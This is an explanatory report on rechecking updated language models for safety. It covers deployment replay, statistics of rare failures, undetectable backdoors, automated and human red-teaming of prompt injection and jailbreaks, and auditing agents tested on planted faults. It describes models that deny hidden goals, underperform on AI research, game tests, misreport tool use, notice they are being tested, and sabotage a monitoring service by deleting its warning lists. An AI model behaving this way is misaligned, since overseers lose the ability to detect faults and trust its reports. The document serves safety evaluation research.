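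*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's test of replay on about 1.3 million real conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. OpenAI cut off each conversation after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. For categories of forbidden content whose frequency later changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7 of 13. Random samples of ordinary use therefore seem to predict ordinary behaviour better than difficult prompts do.

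Replay was less impressive at forecasting exact rates. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming nothing would change. The worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and presents this as a web search. Replay predicted that it would fall from 11 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but it rose to 35. Most of this 21-fold error apparently came from differences between the replay software and the real product, so replaying more conversations would not have fixed it.

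### Two hundred behaviours at once

An audit usually tests many behaviours, and each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. If a developer checks 200 behaviours at the 5% level and the update has changed none of them, about ten will appear to have changed. Roughly half of these will look like improvements. Kaplan's comparisons of models with themselves matched the theory. On one set of questions, 2 of 40 comparisons showed a difference, although no real difference was possible.

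The developer can require stronger evidence for each behaviour by dividing the 5% threshold by 200. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but detecting a rise from 1% to 2% then takes about 6,000 runs per version instead of 2,300. Repeating only the tests that raised an alarm, using fresh runs, requires less testing and would cut ten false alarms to an average of 0.5. But a real change must then show up in two tests, each with an 80% chance of detecting it, so the developer catches it 64% of the time unless the second test is larger.

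Looking for behaviours that nobody has listed takes even more data. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 after its release. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On these assumptions, the rarest behaviour they could count on finding occurs in 0.00286% of replies, or about 1 in 35,000. The 3/n bound for a single known behaviour would have been 1 in 233,000. The audit found no new kind, but there is little evidence that it would always notice one that appeared ten times. The main evidence is that it would have caught calculator hacking in an earlier model.

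### What replay leaves out

Replay works best for failures that resemble old ones. A fixed set of tests contains only situations that someone had thought of or users had met before the update. If the new model has learned to guess passwords, as Mythos 5.1 had, the tests will reveal it only if one of them shows the model a login screen. Old conversations also contain no uses of tools introduced since.

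For this reason *RADE* recommends testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) likewise describes replay as an addition to red-teaming. In its experiments, replay could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. An attacker that adapts to the new model's replies can try requests that ordinary users seldom make but a determined criminal will.

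A successful adaptive attack proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how common it is, because the attacker was searching for it. If the attacker finds nothing, the result applies only to that attacker and budget, and the 3/n bound doesn't extend it to a cleverer attacker. In a fair comparison, the same attacker starts afresh on both snapshots with the same number of attempts, instead of reusing attacks written against the old one.

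### Thirty updates a year

A small risk per update adds up. Suppose that 5% of updates introduce a serious fault and the pipeline finds 70% of such faults. Then 1.5% of updates have a serious fault that the pipeline misses. Over 30 updates in a year, the chance that at least one such update gets through is 1 − 0.985³⁰, or about 36%.

These inputs are illustrative. The detection rate would have to come from audits of models with known faults, and nobody publishes the share of updates that introduce a fault. In the table, the 5% stays fixed and the other inputs vary.

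| Updates per year | Pipeline finds 50% of faults | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 26% | 17% | 6% |
| 30 | 53% | 36% | 14% |

With a 70% detection rate, going from 12 updates a year to 30 roughly doubles the risk. The developer would have to raise the detection rate to nearly 90% to make up for it. A faster pipeline that encourages more frequent updates could therefore leave users worse off, even if each recheck is as good as before.

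The calculation assumes that updates are independent, which is doubtful when the same team, training data and pipeline produce and check them all. In an extreme alternative, all the faults in a given year are of one kind, which the pipeline either always catches (70% of years) or never catches (30%). The chance that at least one fault gets through then falls to about 24%, but in a bad year the pipeline misses every fault, 1.5 on average, and running it again doesn't help. The average number of missed faults is 0.45 a year in both cases, but with dependence they are concentrated in fewer years and are harder to notice and correct.

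If the developer always compares a new snapshot with the one just before it, a fault missed in March becomes part of the baseline in April and no longer appears as a change. Small declines can also accumulate unnoticed. A failure rate that rises by 0.1 percentage points per update will pass almost any single comparison, yet it rises by 3 points over 30 updates. Comparing each snapshot with the last one that received a full assessment avoids both problems.

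### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The 3/n bound treats all clean replies alike, although some came much closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.001, even if a normal test samples one reply and records a refusal.

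Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability in a larger set of queries. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of floods and other record events, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

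In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across their settings for this task, it was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. That margin is wide, but a clean test of 900 queries would otherwise reveal very little about the worst of 90,000. A developer could run the same queries on the old and new snapshots and compare the forecasts to see whether the risk had grown, even before any query produced a harmful reply.

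The method assumes that the test queries come from the same mix as later use and that users do not adapt to the model's answers. Jailbreakers do adapt, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that jailbreaks can make rare failures much more common. The forecast also depends heavily on ten queries, and Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousand times the size of the test set. In most of their experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the model's internal word probabilities, which outside testers often cannot see. Repeated sampling can also estimate this probability, but it takes much more computation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by concentrating on partial replies that seem to be heading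 for a failure. It identifies these from the model's internal activity, so it also requires access to the model's internals.

### Triggers that querying cannot find

So far, this section has assumed that failures are accidents that occur at some rate. A fault hidden on purpose can be much harder to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a malicious trainer can give any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a hidden trigger that nobody else can find by querying the model.

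The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The trainer builds the check into the model, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever output the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as it did before the change. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The proof assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but modern cryptography depends on them.

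This result is consistent with the 3/n bound. The altered model almost never fails on ordinary inputs, so 3,000 clean runs correctly show that its failure rate is low, but the person with the key can still make it fail at will. A faster or more sophisticated automated attacker does not help, because the proof covers every efficient way of choosing queries, including adaptive ones. An update may not remove the trigger either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged.

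An inspector with access to the weights might recognise the signature check, but without the key they still could not find an input that sets it off. For certain simple networks with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even someone with all the weights and training data cannot tell that there is a trigger. The trainer can plant such a trigger by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. These proofs assume that particular mathematical problems are hard, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and they do not cover large language models.

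An attacker who can only corrupt training examples is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if a trigger enters the model only through the labels of poisoned data, a defender can reconstruct the rule behind it, because training that teaches the rule to the model can also teach it to the defender. The defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, and those examples may be the hardest part to find. The result does not cover the other routes, such as editing the weights directly or choosing the random numbers.

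A company rechecking its own model mainly has to worry about poisoned data or a disloyal employee. A state inspecting a rival's model faces the situation in the 2022 proof, because the party that trained the model may be hiding something. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove that it ran the agreed training procedure correctly. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, for example by having the inspector supply them.

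## Contests between automated and human attackers

An automated attacker may find nothing wrong with an updated model because the model is robust or because the attacker is weak. Researchers judge an attacker's strength by comparing it with people who attack the same targets. A crowd of people beat the automated attacker in a large comparison from 2025, but an automated attacker won by a wide margin in one from 2026. Automated attackers did improve in between, but the studies also gave the two sides different numbers of attempts and counted success differently, so the real change is probably smaller than the difference between the headline figures.

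### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, specialises in prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text where a model will read it, so that the model obeys the text instead of its user or developer. The text might be in an email, a web page or a file that the model opens during another task. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user asks for forbidden help.

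*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training that started with GPT-5.5 and used self-play reinforcement learning, in which an attacker, GPT-Red, and a group of defenders practise against each other and both have their weights adjusted according to the rewards they earn. In each round, the software chooses a defender, an ordinary task such as a web search, and a harmful goal such as sending private data to an outsider. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises it. When GPT-Red submits a final version, the software inserts it into the task and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does the harmful thing. The defender earns one if it resists and also finishes the user's task, because a model that refused everything would be hard to attack but useless.

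Each environment has a threat model, which sets out what the attacker may see and change. GPT-Red can usually see the user's latest message and the item it will tamper with. It can alter only one tool result or a few unprotected files, in a limited number of trials. An attack that breaks these rules gets no reward, because otherwise GPT-Red could win by rewriting parts of the system that no outsider controls. After a trial, GPT-Red sometimes sees the defender's full run and the probabilities the defender gave to each word, information a real attacker would seldom have.

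When OpenAI trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Training against a varied group of defenders led it to look for each model's own weaknesses. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the other eight, which is a good reason to let the attacker start afresh on each snapshot. With the same number of queries, an attacker that revised its attack after each reply succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts.

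Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. A rerun takes far less because it uses the finished attacker, although GPT-Red may need more training as its targets improve.

### The 84% and the 13%

According to OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios came from a replica of a public contest that Gray Swan held in late 2025, and they differed from those in GPT-Red's training. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in the original contest, which offered $40,000 in prizes. In each of the 41 scenarios, an AI agent had an ordinary job, such as sorting email, and the attacker tried to make it take a specific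 harmful action.

It is unclear what the 13% measures. It is probably an average over individual human attacks, since Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison in terms of average success rates. In that case, OpenAI compared the attack that GPT-Red settled on after practice with a typical human one. The 13% can't be the share of scenarios in which anyone beat GPT-5.1 in the public contest. Gray Swan later put together a collection with at most nine successful attacks per model and scenario. It includes 109 attacks that beat GPT-5.1, which must come from at least 13 of the 41 scenarios (32%). Another possibility is that the replica ran GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on, while the public contest had it off.

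The human and automated attackers may not have had equal conditions. People in the contest could try an attack, read the agent's reply and revise before submitting, much as GPT-Red does. But they divided their time among models and scenarios as they liked, and GPT-5.1, which was added halfway through, received the fewest attempts of any model. OpenAI's post gives no time limit or number of attempts for either side.

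The post also doesn't say whether GPT-Red had to hide its attacks. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's reply to its user gave no hint that anything was wrong. Against the more robust models, only 24% to 46% of the attacks that caused the harmful action met this requirement. Without it, an attacker's success rate could be two to four times as high.

Even so, the automated attacker's lead over humans is probably real. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test attacks on the target, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of trials.

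The share of scenarios an attacker breaks depends heavily on how many attempts it makes at each. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker will break 13% of scenarios with 14 attempts at each, and 84% with 182.

The two ways of counting can also show very different gaps between the same models. In the public contest, attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. But people broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37, less than a threefold difference. If the roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus had been spread evenly across the scenarios and equally likely to succeed, they would have broken it in about 80% of them. They broke it in 35%, so its weaknesses were probably concentrated in particular scenarios.

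The contest judged each attack only once. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though reruns against the more robust models still succeeded at least half the time. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing one replay, but only a 3% chance of failing all five of five replays.

OpenAI's other two tests had no human attackers. In one, GPT-Red attacked Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. It practised on a close simulation, then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, getting Vendy to order a product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. A developer can therefore find real faults by attacking a copy, at least when the copy closely matches the real system.

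In the other test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each attempted ten data-theft tasks three times against a coding agent. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones. The sample of ten tasks is small, but the result suggests that using a stronger attacker adds little to a rerun made up of easy tests.

### Persistence and crowds

Earlier evidence for automation comes from Crucible, a site where the security company Dreadnode invites people to attack protected language models, for instance by getting them to reveal a secret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% for those who worked by hand. The automated group did better on 25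 of the 30 challenges, though often with only a handful of users.

Automation here meant that a person ran a program, which might simply have tried many variations. In more than half of the automated cases, the user also did some of the work by hand. Users chose their own method, so the more skilled or determined ones may have automated. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, partly because the researchers labelled sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and those of ten or fewer as manual. Someone who gave up after five tries therefore counted as a manual failure.

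Much of the 22-point gap may therefore come from persistence. This hardly matters for reverification, because automation makes persistence easy, but it makes the study weak evidence about whether machines generate better attacks.

When people succeeded by hand, they were faster than automated attacks, taking a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6. This comparison is also uneven, because users had little reason to write a program for a challenge they could solve in a minute or two. Mulla and colleagues suggest that automation suits systematic searching and people suit creative leaps, though on one challenge they class as systematic exploration, people were 6.7 times faster.

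*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared human attackers with an automated search program, and the people did better. A language model proposed attacks, another model scored the results, and the program kept the promising attacks to modify further, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The people came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both sides attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every one.

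The contest compared a crowd of people with a single run of an automated search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. The search might have done better with several fresh starts, since its results varied a good deal from run to run and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. With a fixed budget, a developer would probably learn more from several short runs than from one long one.

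This result differs from OpenAI's for at least two reasons. Nasr and colleagues gave people credit for a scenario if any one of them succeeded, which is the most favourable way to score a group, and OpenAI apparently did not. The automated attackers also differed, as the search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model with no special training for the job, while OpenAI trained GPT-Red at great expense.

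Both studies used tasks that suit automated attackers, because software can check whether the target sent the email or ran the command. The attacker therefore gets quick and mostly reliable feedback after each try. This advantage largely disappears when only an expert can tell whether an attack has worked.

Nasr and colleagues also show that old attacks are a poor substitute for an active attacker. On the test set they used for prompt injection, the standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, so a developer who replayed only that attack would have reported a perfect score. The search broke the same model, with no added defences, in 75% of cases.

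### Success rate and coverage

A high success rate can go with poor coverage, as it did in 2022, when most of the questions from Perez and colleagues' attacker came to rely on the word "invisible". Nasr and colleagues' comparison gives a rough measure of coverage. People had shown that all 29 of its scenarios could be broken, so the search's 69% success rate is also the share of known failures it found. A developer relying on the search alone would have wrongly passed the other nine scenarios. GPT-Red's 84% cannot be read this way, because nobody knows how many of the remaining scenarios could be broken.

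Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, try to measure breadth directly. They give the attacker written policies, such as a list of 14 kinds of harmful content, and let it think of its own examples. They then calculate three scores:

- Coverage is the share of combinations of policy and language in which the attacker finds more than 1,000 distinct successful prompts in 10,000 tries. With 14 policies and eight languages, there are 112 combinations.
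- Diversity is the average number of separate topics among 1,000 successful prompts for one combination.
- Fidelity is how closely the prompts resemble real users' messages, according to a small language model trained on such messages. Hu and colleagues calculate it only for English.

Coverage, diversity and fidelity compete when computing power is limited. Relying on a few effective tricks raises coverage but lowers diversity, and strange wording may get past a model's defences but lowers fidelity, because few real users would write it. Hu and colleagues suggest favouring coverage when looking for risks, diversity when producing training data, and fidelity when estimating how often a product will fail in use. A developer rechecking an update would want both to find risks and to estimate the failure rate, which may take two separate runs.

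Their coverage score measures something narrower than whether an attacker finds most of the failures that matter. An attacker that found 900 working prompts for every policy in every language would score zero, even though one prompt might be enough to cause serious harm. A high score can come from either a good attacker or a weak target. The score also leaves out any harm for which nobody has written a policy.

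Still, measuring variety is better than ignoring it. *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes an experiment that trained attackers and defenders together on code security. Without the parts of the method that kept the attackers varied, their strategies covered 3.2 of six dimensions instead of 5.4. The main score fell by only 1.2 points, so someone watching only that score would hardly have noticed the loss. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) also names diversity as a weak point of attackers based on language models, along with correctly labelling which attacks worked.

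Human coverage is uneven too. In the Gray Swan contest, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A small team without this person might have missed the weakness. People also kept finding successful attacks at a roughly steady rate until the end, so 272,000 attempts had not found everything, although many successes were variations on earlier ones.

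Automated attackers can find new methods. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a class of attack, and the company updated its Atlas browser agent after internal automated red-teaming uncovered a new class of prompt injection. The class credited to GPT-Red was also the most successful of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the human contest, so people may well have found it at about the same time.

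The contests didn't test the ability to think of a new kind of harm, because people had written every scenario in advance, including the attacker's goal. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would not.

### Where automated attackers are weak

Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks. The Gray Swan contest had a similar gap because each attacker got one piece of text into the agent's task and could not respond to what the agent did next. The results therefore provide little evidence about a patient attacker who builds trust over a long exchange. Other languages are also easy to neglect, because a developer needs attacks, policies and graders that work in each one.

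To train GPT-Red on jailbreaks, OpenAI scored each reply by how close it came to the most harmful answer possible. In specialist fields such as biology and chemistry, this requires knowing what that answer would be and whether the target's version would work. An attacker without this knowledge may count a confident but useless reply as a success, or drop a promising line of attack because it doesn't recognise a partial success.

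An automated attacker may also refuse to run the most sensitive tests, because companies train most language models not to write harmful requests. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attacker without safety guardrails for this reason, and Wallace and colleagues used a similar internal model in some of their experiments. Outside testers often have to use public models. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, which is sensible given what it can do but leaves others, including foreign governments, with weaker attackers.

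An attacking model's refusals to write tests can make the target look safer than the evidence supports. Suppose a developer plans 100 tests on each of ten topics, and the attacker refuses to write 80 of those on biological weapons. If the target passes the other 20, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for that topic is about 14%, compared with about 3% if it had passed all 100. An average over all topics would barely show this, so the pipeline should count refusals by topic and report them next to the failures. Tests that the attacker has made milder are harder to spot, and someone has to read a sample to find them.

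### Measuring attacks in hours and dollars

Comparing human and automated attackers by money or working time is fairer than comparing them by number of attempts, because a human attempt takes minutes of skilled work and an automated one may cost a few cents.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and found that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one method that works for a wide range of requests) for less than an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer could use the same measure to check an updated model. If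 the cost of jailbreaking it fell from $14,000 to $1,000 after the update, the developer would have a clear warning, even though a determined attacker might eventually have broken both versions.

Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the UK AI Security Institute's attackers took about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The attackers eventually broke every system, and more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

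These times are short enough to fit into a rerun. Preparing a human exercise can take much longer, but a few experienced attackers who already know the product could spend a day on each new snapshot. If they failed to break a well-defended model that day, it would still be only modest evidence of the model's robustness, since they might have succeeded on the second day. This work is starting to be automated too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

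### Which misuse tests a machine can rerun

An automated attacker can take over a test from human attackers when the goal is clear, software can check the outcome, and the attacker has already broken comparable models. Tests of prompt injection through text now meet all three conditions, but other misuse tests meet only some of them.

| Misuse test | Who should rerun it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
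| Prompt injection through text | Machine | The same number of attempts on both snapshots, and a person to check some of the successes |
| Attacks that people found earlier | Machine | Several replays of each attack |
| Harmful requests under a written policy | Mostly machine | A count of the attacker's refusals, and people to settle borderline cases |
| Images, long conversations and less-tested languages | Machine and people | Proof that the attacker can break a model known to be weak there |
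| Specialist biology and chemistry | People, with machine help | Experts who can judge whether an answer would work |
| A new tool or a new kind of harm | People first | Someone to write the scenario, which a machine can then repeat |

If an update has weakened a robust model, the old attacks most likely to reveal it are those that beat strong models. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus.

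GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attack comes in the user's own message, but this result should be interpreted with care because OpenAI had used GPT-Red to train the model. GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted the whole set of human attacks from the Gray Swan contest, after a person corrected one grading mistake. New human attacks would be a stronger test, because those in the set were older and had beaten other models.

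The automated tests of the retrained coding assistant would fit into the days already scheduled for running the audit. Human testers could spend those days on whatever the update has added, such as a new tool.

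## Audits run by AI agents: planted faults and models that notice the test

In the contests, people told the attackers what to make the target do. An auditor has to find a model's faults without knowing what they are or whether there are any. To measure how well an auditor does this, researchers plant a fault by deliberately giving a model an unwanted behaviour, then check whether the auditor can identify it without being told what it is. Because the researchers know the right answer, the share of planted faults the auditor finds is the most direct measure of coverage, though only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

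### Three auditing agents

In 2025, Anthropic built three auditing agents and tested each one on models with known faults.

The investigator tries to work out what is wrong with a single model. It can question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read the model's internal activity. Anthropic tested the investigator with a game it had earlier set for human researchers, in which the target had a goal it had learned to keep secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams had found the goal. The investigator found it in only 13% of runs under realistic conditions, partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas.

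Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs had been independent, just four of them would have produced at least one correct answer 43% of the time. So many of the runs probably made the same mistakes, or the combining step often failed to recognise the right answer. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse elsewhere.

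The evaluation agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has already named, such as sycophancy. Anthropic used system prompts to make a model show each of ten behaviours. A test counted as valid if it could distinguish the altered model from the ordinary one, and 88% of the agent's tests could. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports five runs per model, so about six of the 50 tests failed. The agent struggled with subtle behaviours, such as self-promotion and doing deliberately poor work on AI research. It also struggled with a model that wrote code to pass specific tests without solving the problem, because this behaviour was hard to provoke.

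The third agent does broad red-teaming and comes closest to a routine recheck. It holds hundreds of conversations with the target in parallel, looking for anything concerning, and a person then reviews the many transcripts it flags. It uncovered seven of the ten planted behaviours. According to VentureBeat, it had the same difficulties as the evaluation agent.

With only ten behaviours, a score of seven is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The earlier estimate of how often a faulty update gets through depends heavily on that rate. With 30 updates a year, 5% of them faulty, the chance of missing at least one faulty update is 15% if the pipeline finds 89% of faults and 60% if it finds 40%.

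The agents may not have caused the trouble with self-promotion. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested the same ten behaviours with a newer tool and distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one on all but self-promotion. When they read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. A planted fault is useful for scoring an audit only if the original model doesn't already have it.

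### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench is a much larger set of planted faults. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Most models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them to deny the behaviour. A milder form of this training showed the model good evasive answers, and a stronger form also penalised confessions.

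The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned the target, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best of the 12 extra tools. That tool has another model write many fragments of text, makes the target continue them outside the usual chat format, and shows the auditor the results. Tools that read or alter the target's internal activity helped less, even though they need access that outside testers seldom get.

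Success in AuditBench depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time against models trained on documents and given the milder denial training. Against models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger denial training, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor checking a real update doesn't know which of these cases it resembles, so no single detection rate from AuditBench applies to that update.

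Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a fault from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Their auditor was also told that every target had a planted behaviour. In a real recheck, most snapshots may have no serious fault, and the auditor must be able to report that. AuditBench has no fault-free models, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

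In another way, planted faults may be harder to find than real ones, because developers don't normally train a model to deny its bad habits. Some real faults, such as Mythos 5.1's password-guessing and GPT-4o's sycophancy, were quite open. For faults like these, the main difficulty is thinking of the right situation to test.

Auditing agents have also found behaviours that nobody planted. The broad red-teaming agent found several that Anthropic described in its Claude 4 system card, including a "spiritual bliss" state that some conversations drifted into. These finds show that the agents work on ordinary models, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from them without knowing how many other behaviours the agents missed. A developer could get a more relevant rate by planting faults in its own new snapshot, using its own training methods, and running its usual audit without telling the reviewers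 which copies are faulty. Anthropic has done something similar with Petri.

### Petri from the seed to the score

In Petri, as in the coding-assistant audit described earlier, the auditor plans a scene from a seed, plays the user and makes up the tools' results. One standard seed tests whether the target flatters the delusions of a user in a manic episode. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation. It can also write the opening words of the target's reply, although many frontier models no longer allow this.

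Rollback, in which the auditor rewinds the conversation and tries a different approach, makes it hard to decide how to count a session. For example, the target may say it suspects a test in one branch but show no suspicion after the auditor rewinds. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports three figures: whether a behavior occurred in the last branch of the conversation, whether it occurred in any branch, and the share of branches in which it occurred. A developer comparing two snapshots of a model has to use the same figure for both.

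The grader scores each dimension from 1 to 10 and gives a written reason for each score, citing particular messages. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version has 38 dimensions and more than 170 seeds. A full run allows up to 30 turns per seed and typically takes a few hours.

In Petri's first published run, in October 2025, Anthropic tested 14 frontier models with 111 seeds. Average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, just ahead of GPT-5, but Anthropic warned that the comparison was complicated because Sonnet often speculated about whether it was being tested. Some models also tried to report their employer's wrongdoing to outsiders, sometimes when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic then varied the scenario one factor at a time and found that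 models did this much less often when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act. Someone designing the test by hand would have had to build each variant separately.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and several measures to make the scenarios more realistic. It used two auditors and three graders from different companies, which produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores for each target. Version 3 separated the auditor from the target so that users can modify one without the other. It also brought in Bloom, for studying one behaviour in depth, and an add-on called Dish for testing coding agents. With this version, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

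Bloom is useful once someone knows which behaviour to measure. An agent works out what the behaviour involves, writes many scenarios that might bring it out, and runs them. A grader then scores the results. The main output is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. If a Petri audit of the retrained coding assistant found one deletion without approval, Bloom could generate 100 scenarios about approvals and estimate how often the assistant makes such deletions. Gupta and colleagues built tests for four behaviours and ran them on 16 models in a few days.

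Comparing an old snapshot with a new one requires care with both tools. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that Petri's auditor, by default, invents different files, users and software every time, so two runs of one seed may be quite different tests. Results also depend on which model is the auditor. When Gupta and colleagues had GPT-5 run the conversations, a model with a planted habit of growing ever more enthusiastic scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary model, compared with about 6 points higher with other auditors. A developer that replaces its auditor between two checks could easily mistake the auditor's effect for a change in the target.

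### What people still have to read

An audit of a new snapshot yields average scores, a written summary and thousands of transcripts. Anthropic tested how useful each of these is by running a lightweight version of its real pre-release audit on five models, three of which it had trained to sabotage its own work. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used about 700 seeds and 2,100 transcripts. One saboteur was asked to repair a monitoring service that kept crashing, and its fix deleted the lists of warning signs that the service searched for.

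Only one saboteur was apparent from the averages and the summary. Bowman, who didn't know which models were which, correctly identified all five within the two hours allowed, mostly by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. The evidence in those transcripts was often plain. The grader had nearly always flagged the sabotage in the individual transcript, but it was left out of the summary and obscured by the averaging.

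An average score can hide rare sabotage. If 1% of transcripts contain blatant sabotage and receive the worst possible score, the average on a scale from 0 to 1 rises by at most 0.01. The extra training had also made all five models more erratic than ordinary Claude models, and this generic misbehaviour obscured the sabotage. Compared with the production version of Sonnet 4.5, all three sabotaging models would have stood out, but so would the two harmless ones. An update that makes a model generally more erratic would cause the same problem, and someone would have to read transcripts to find out whether the higher scores also reflected something worse.

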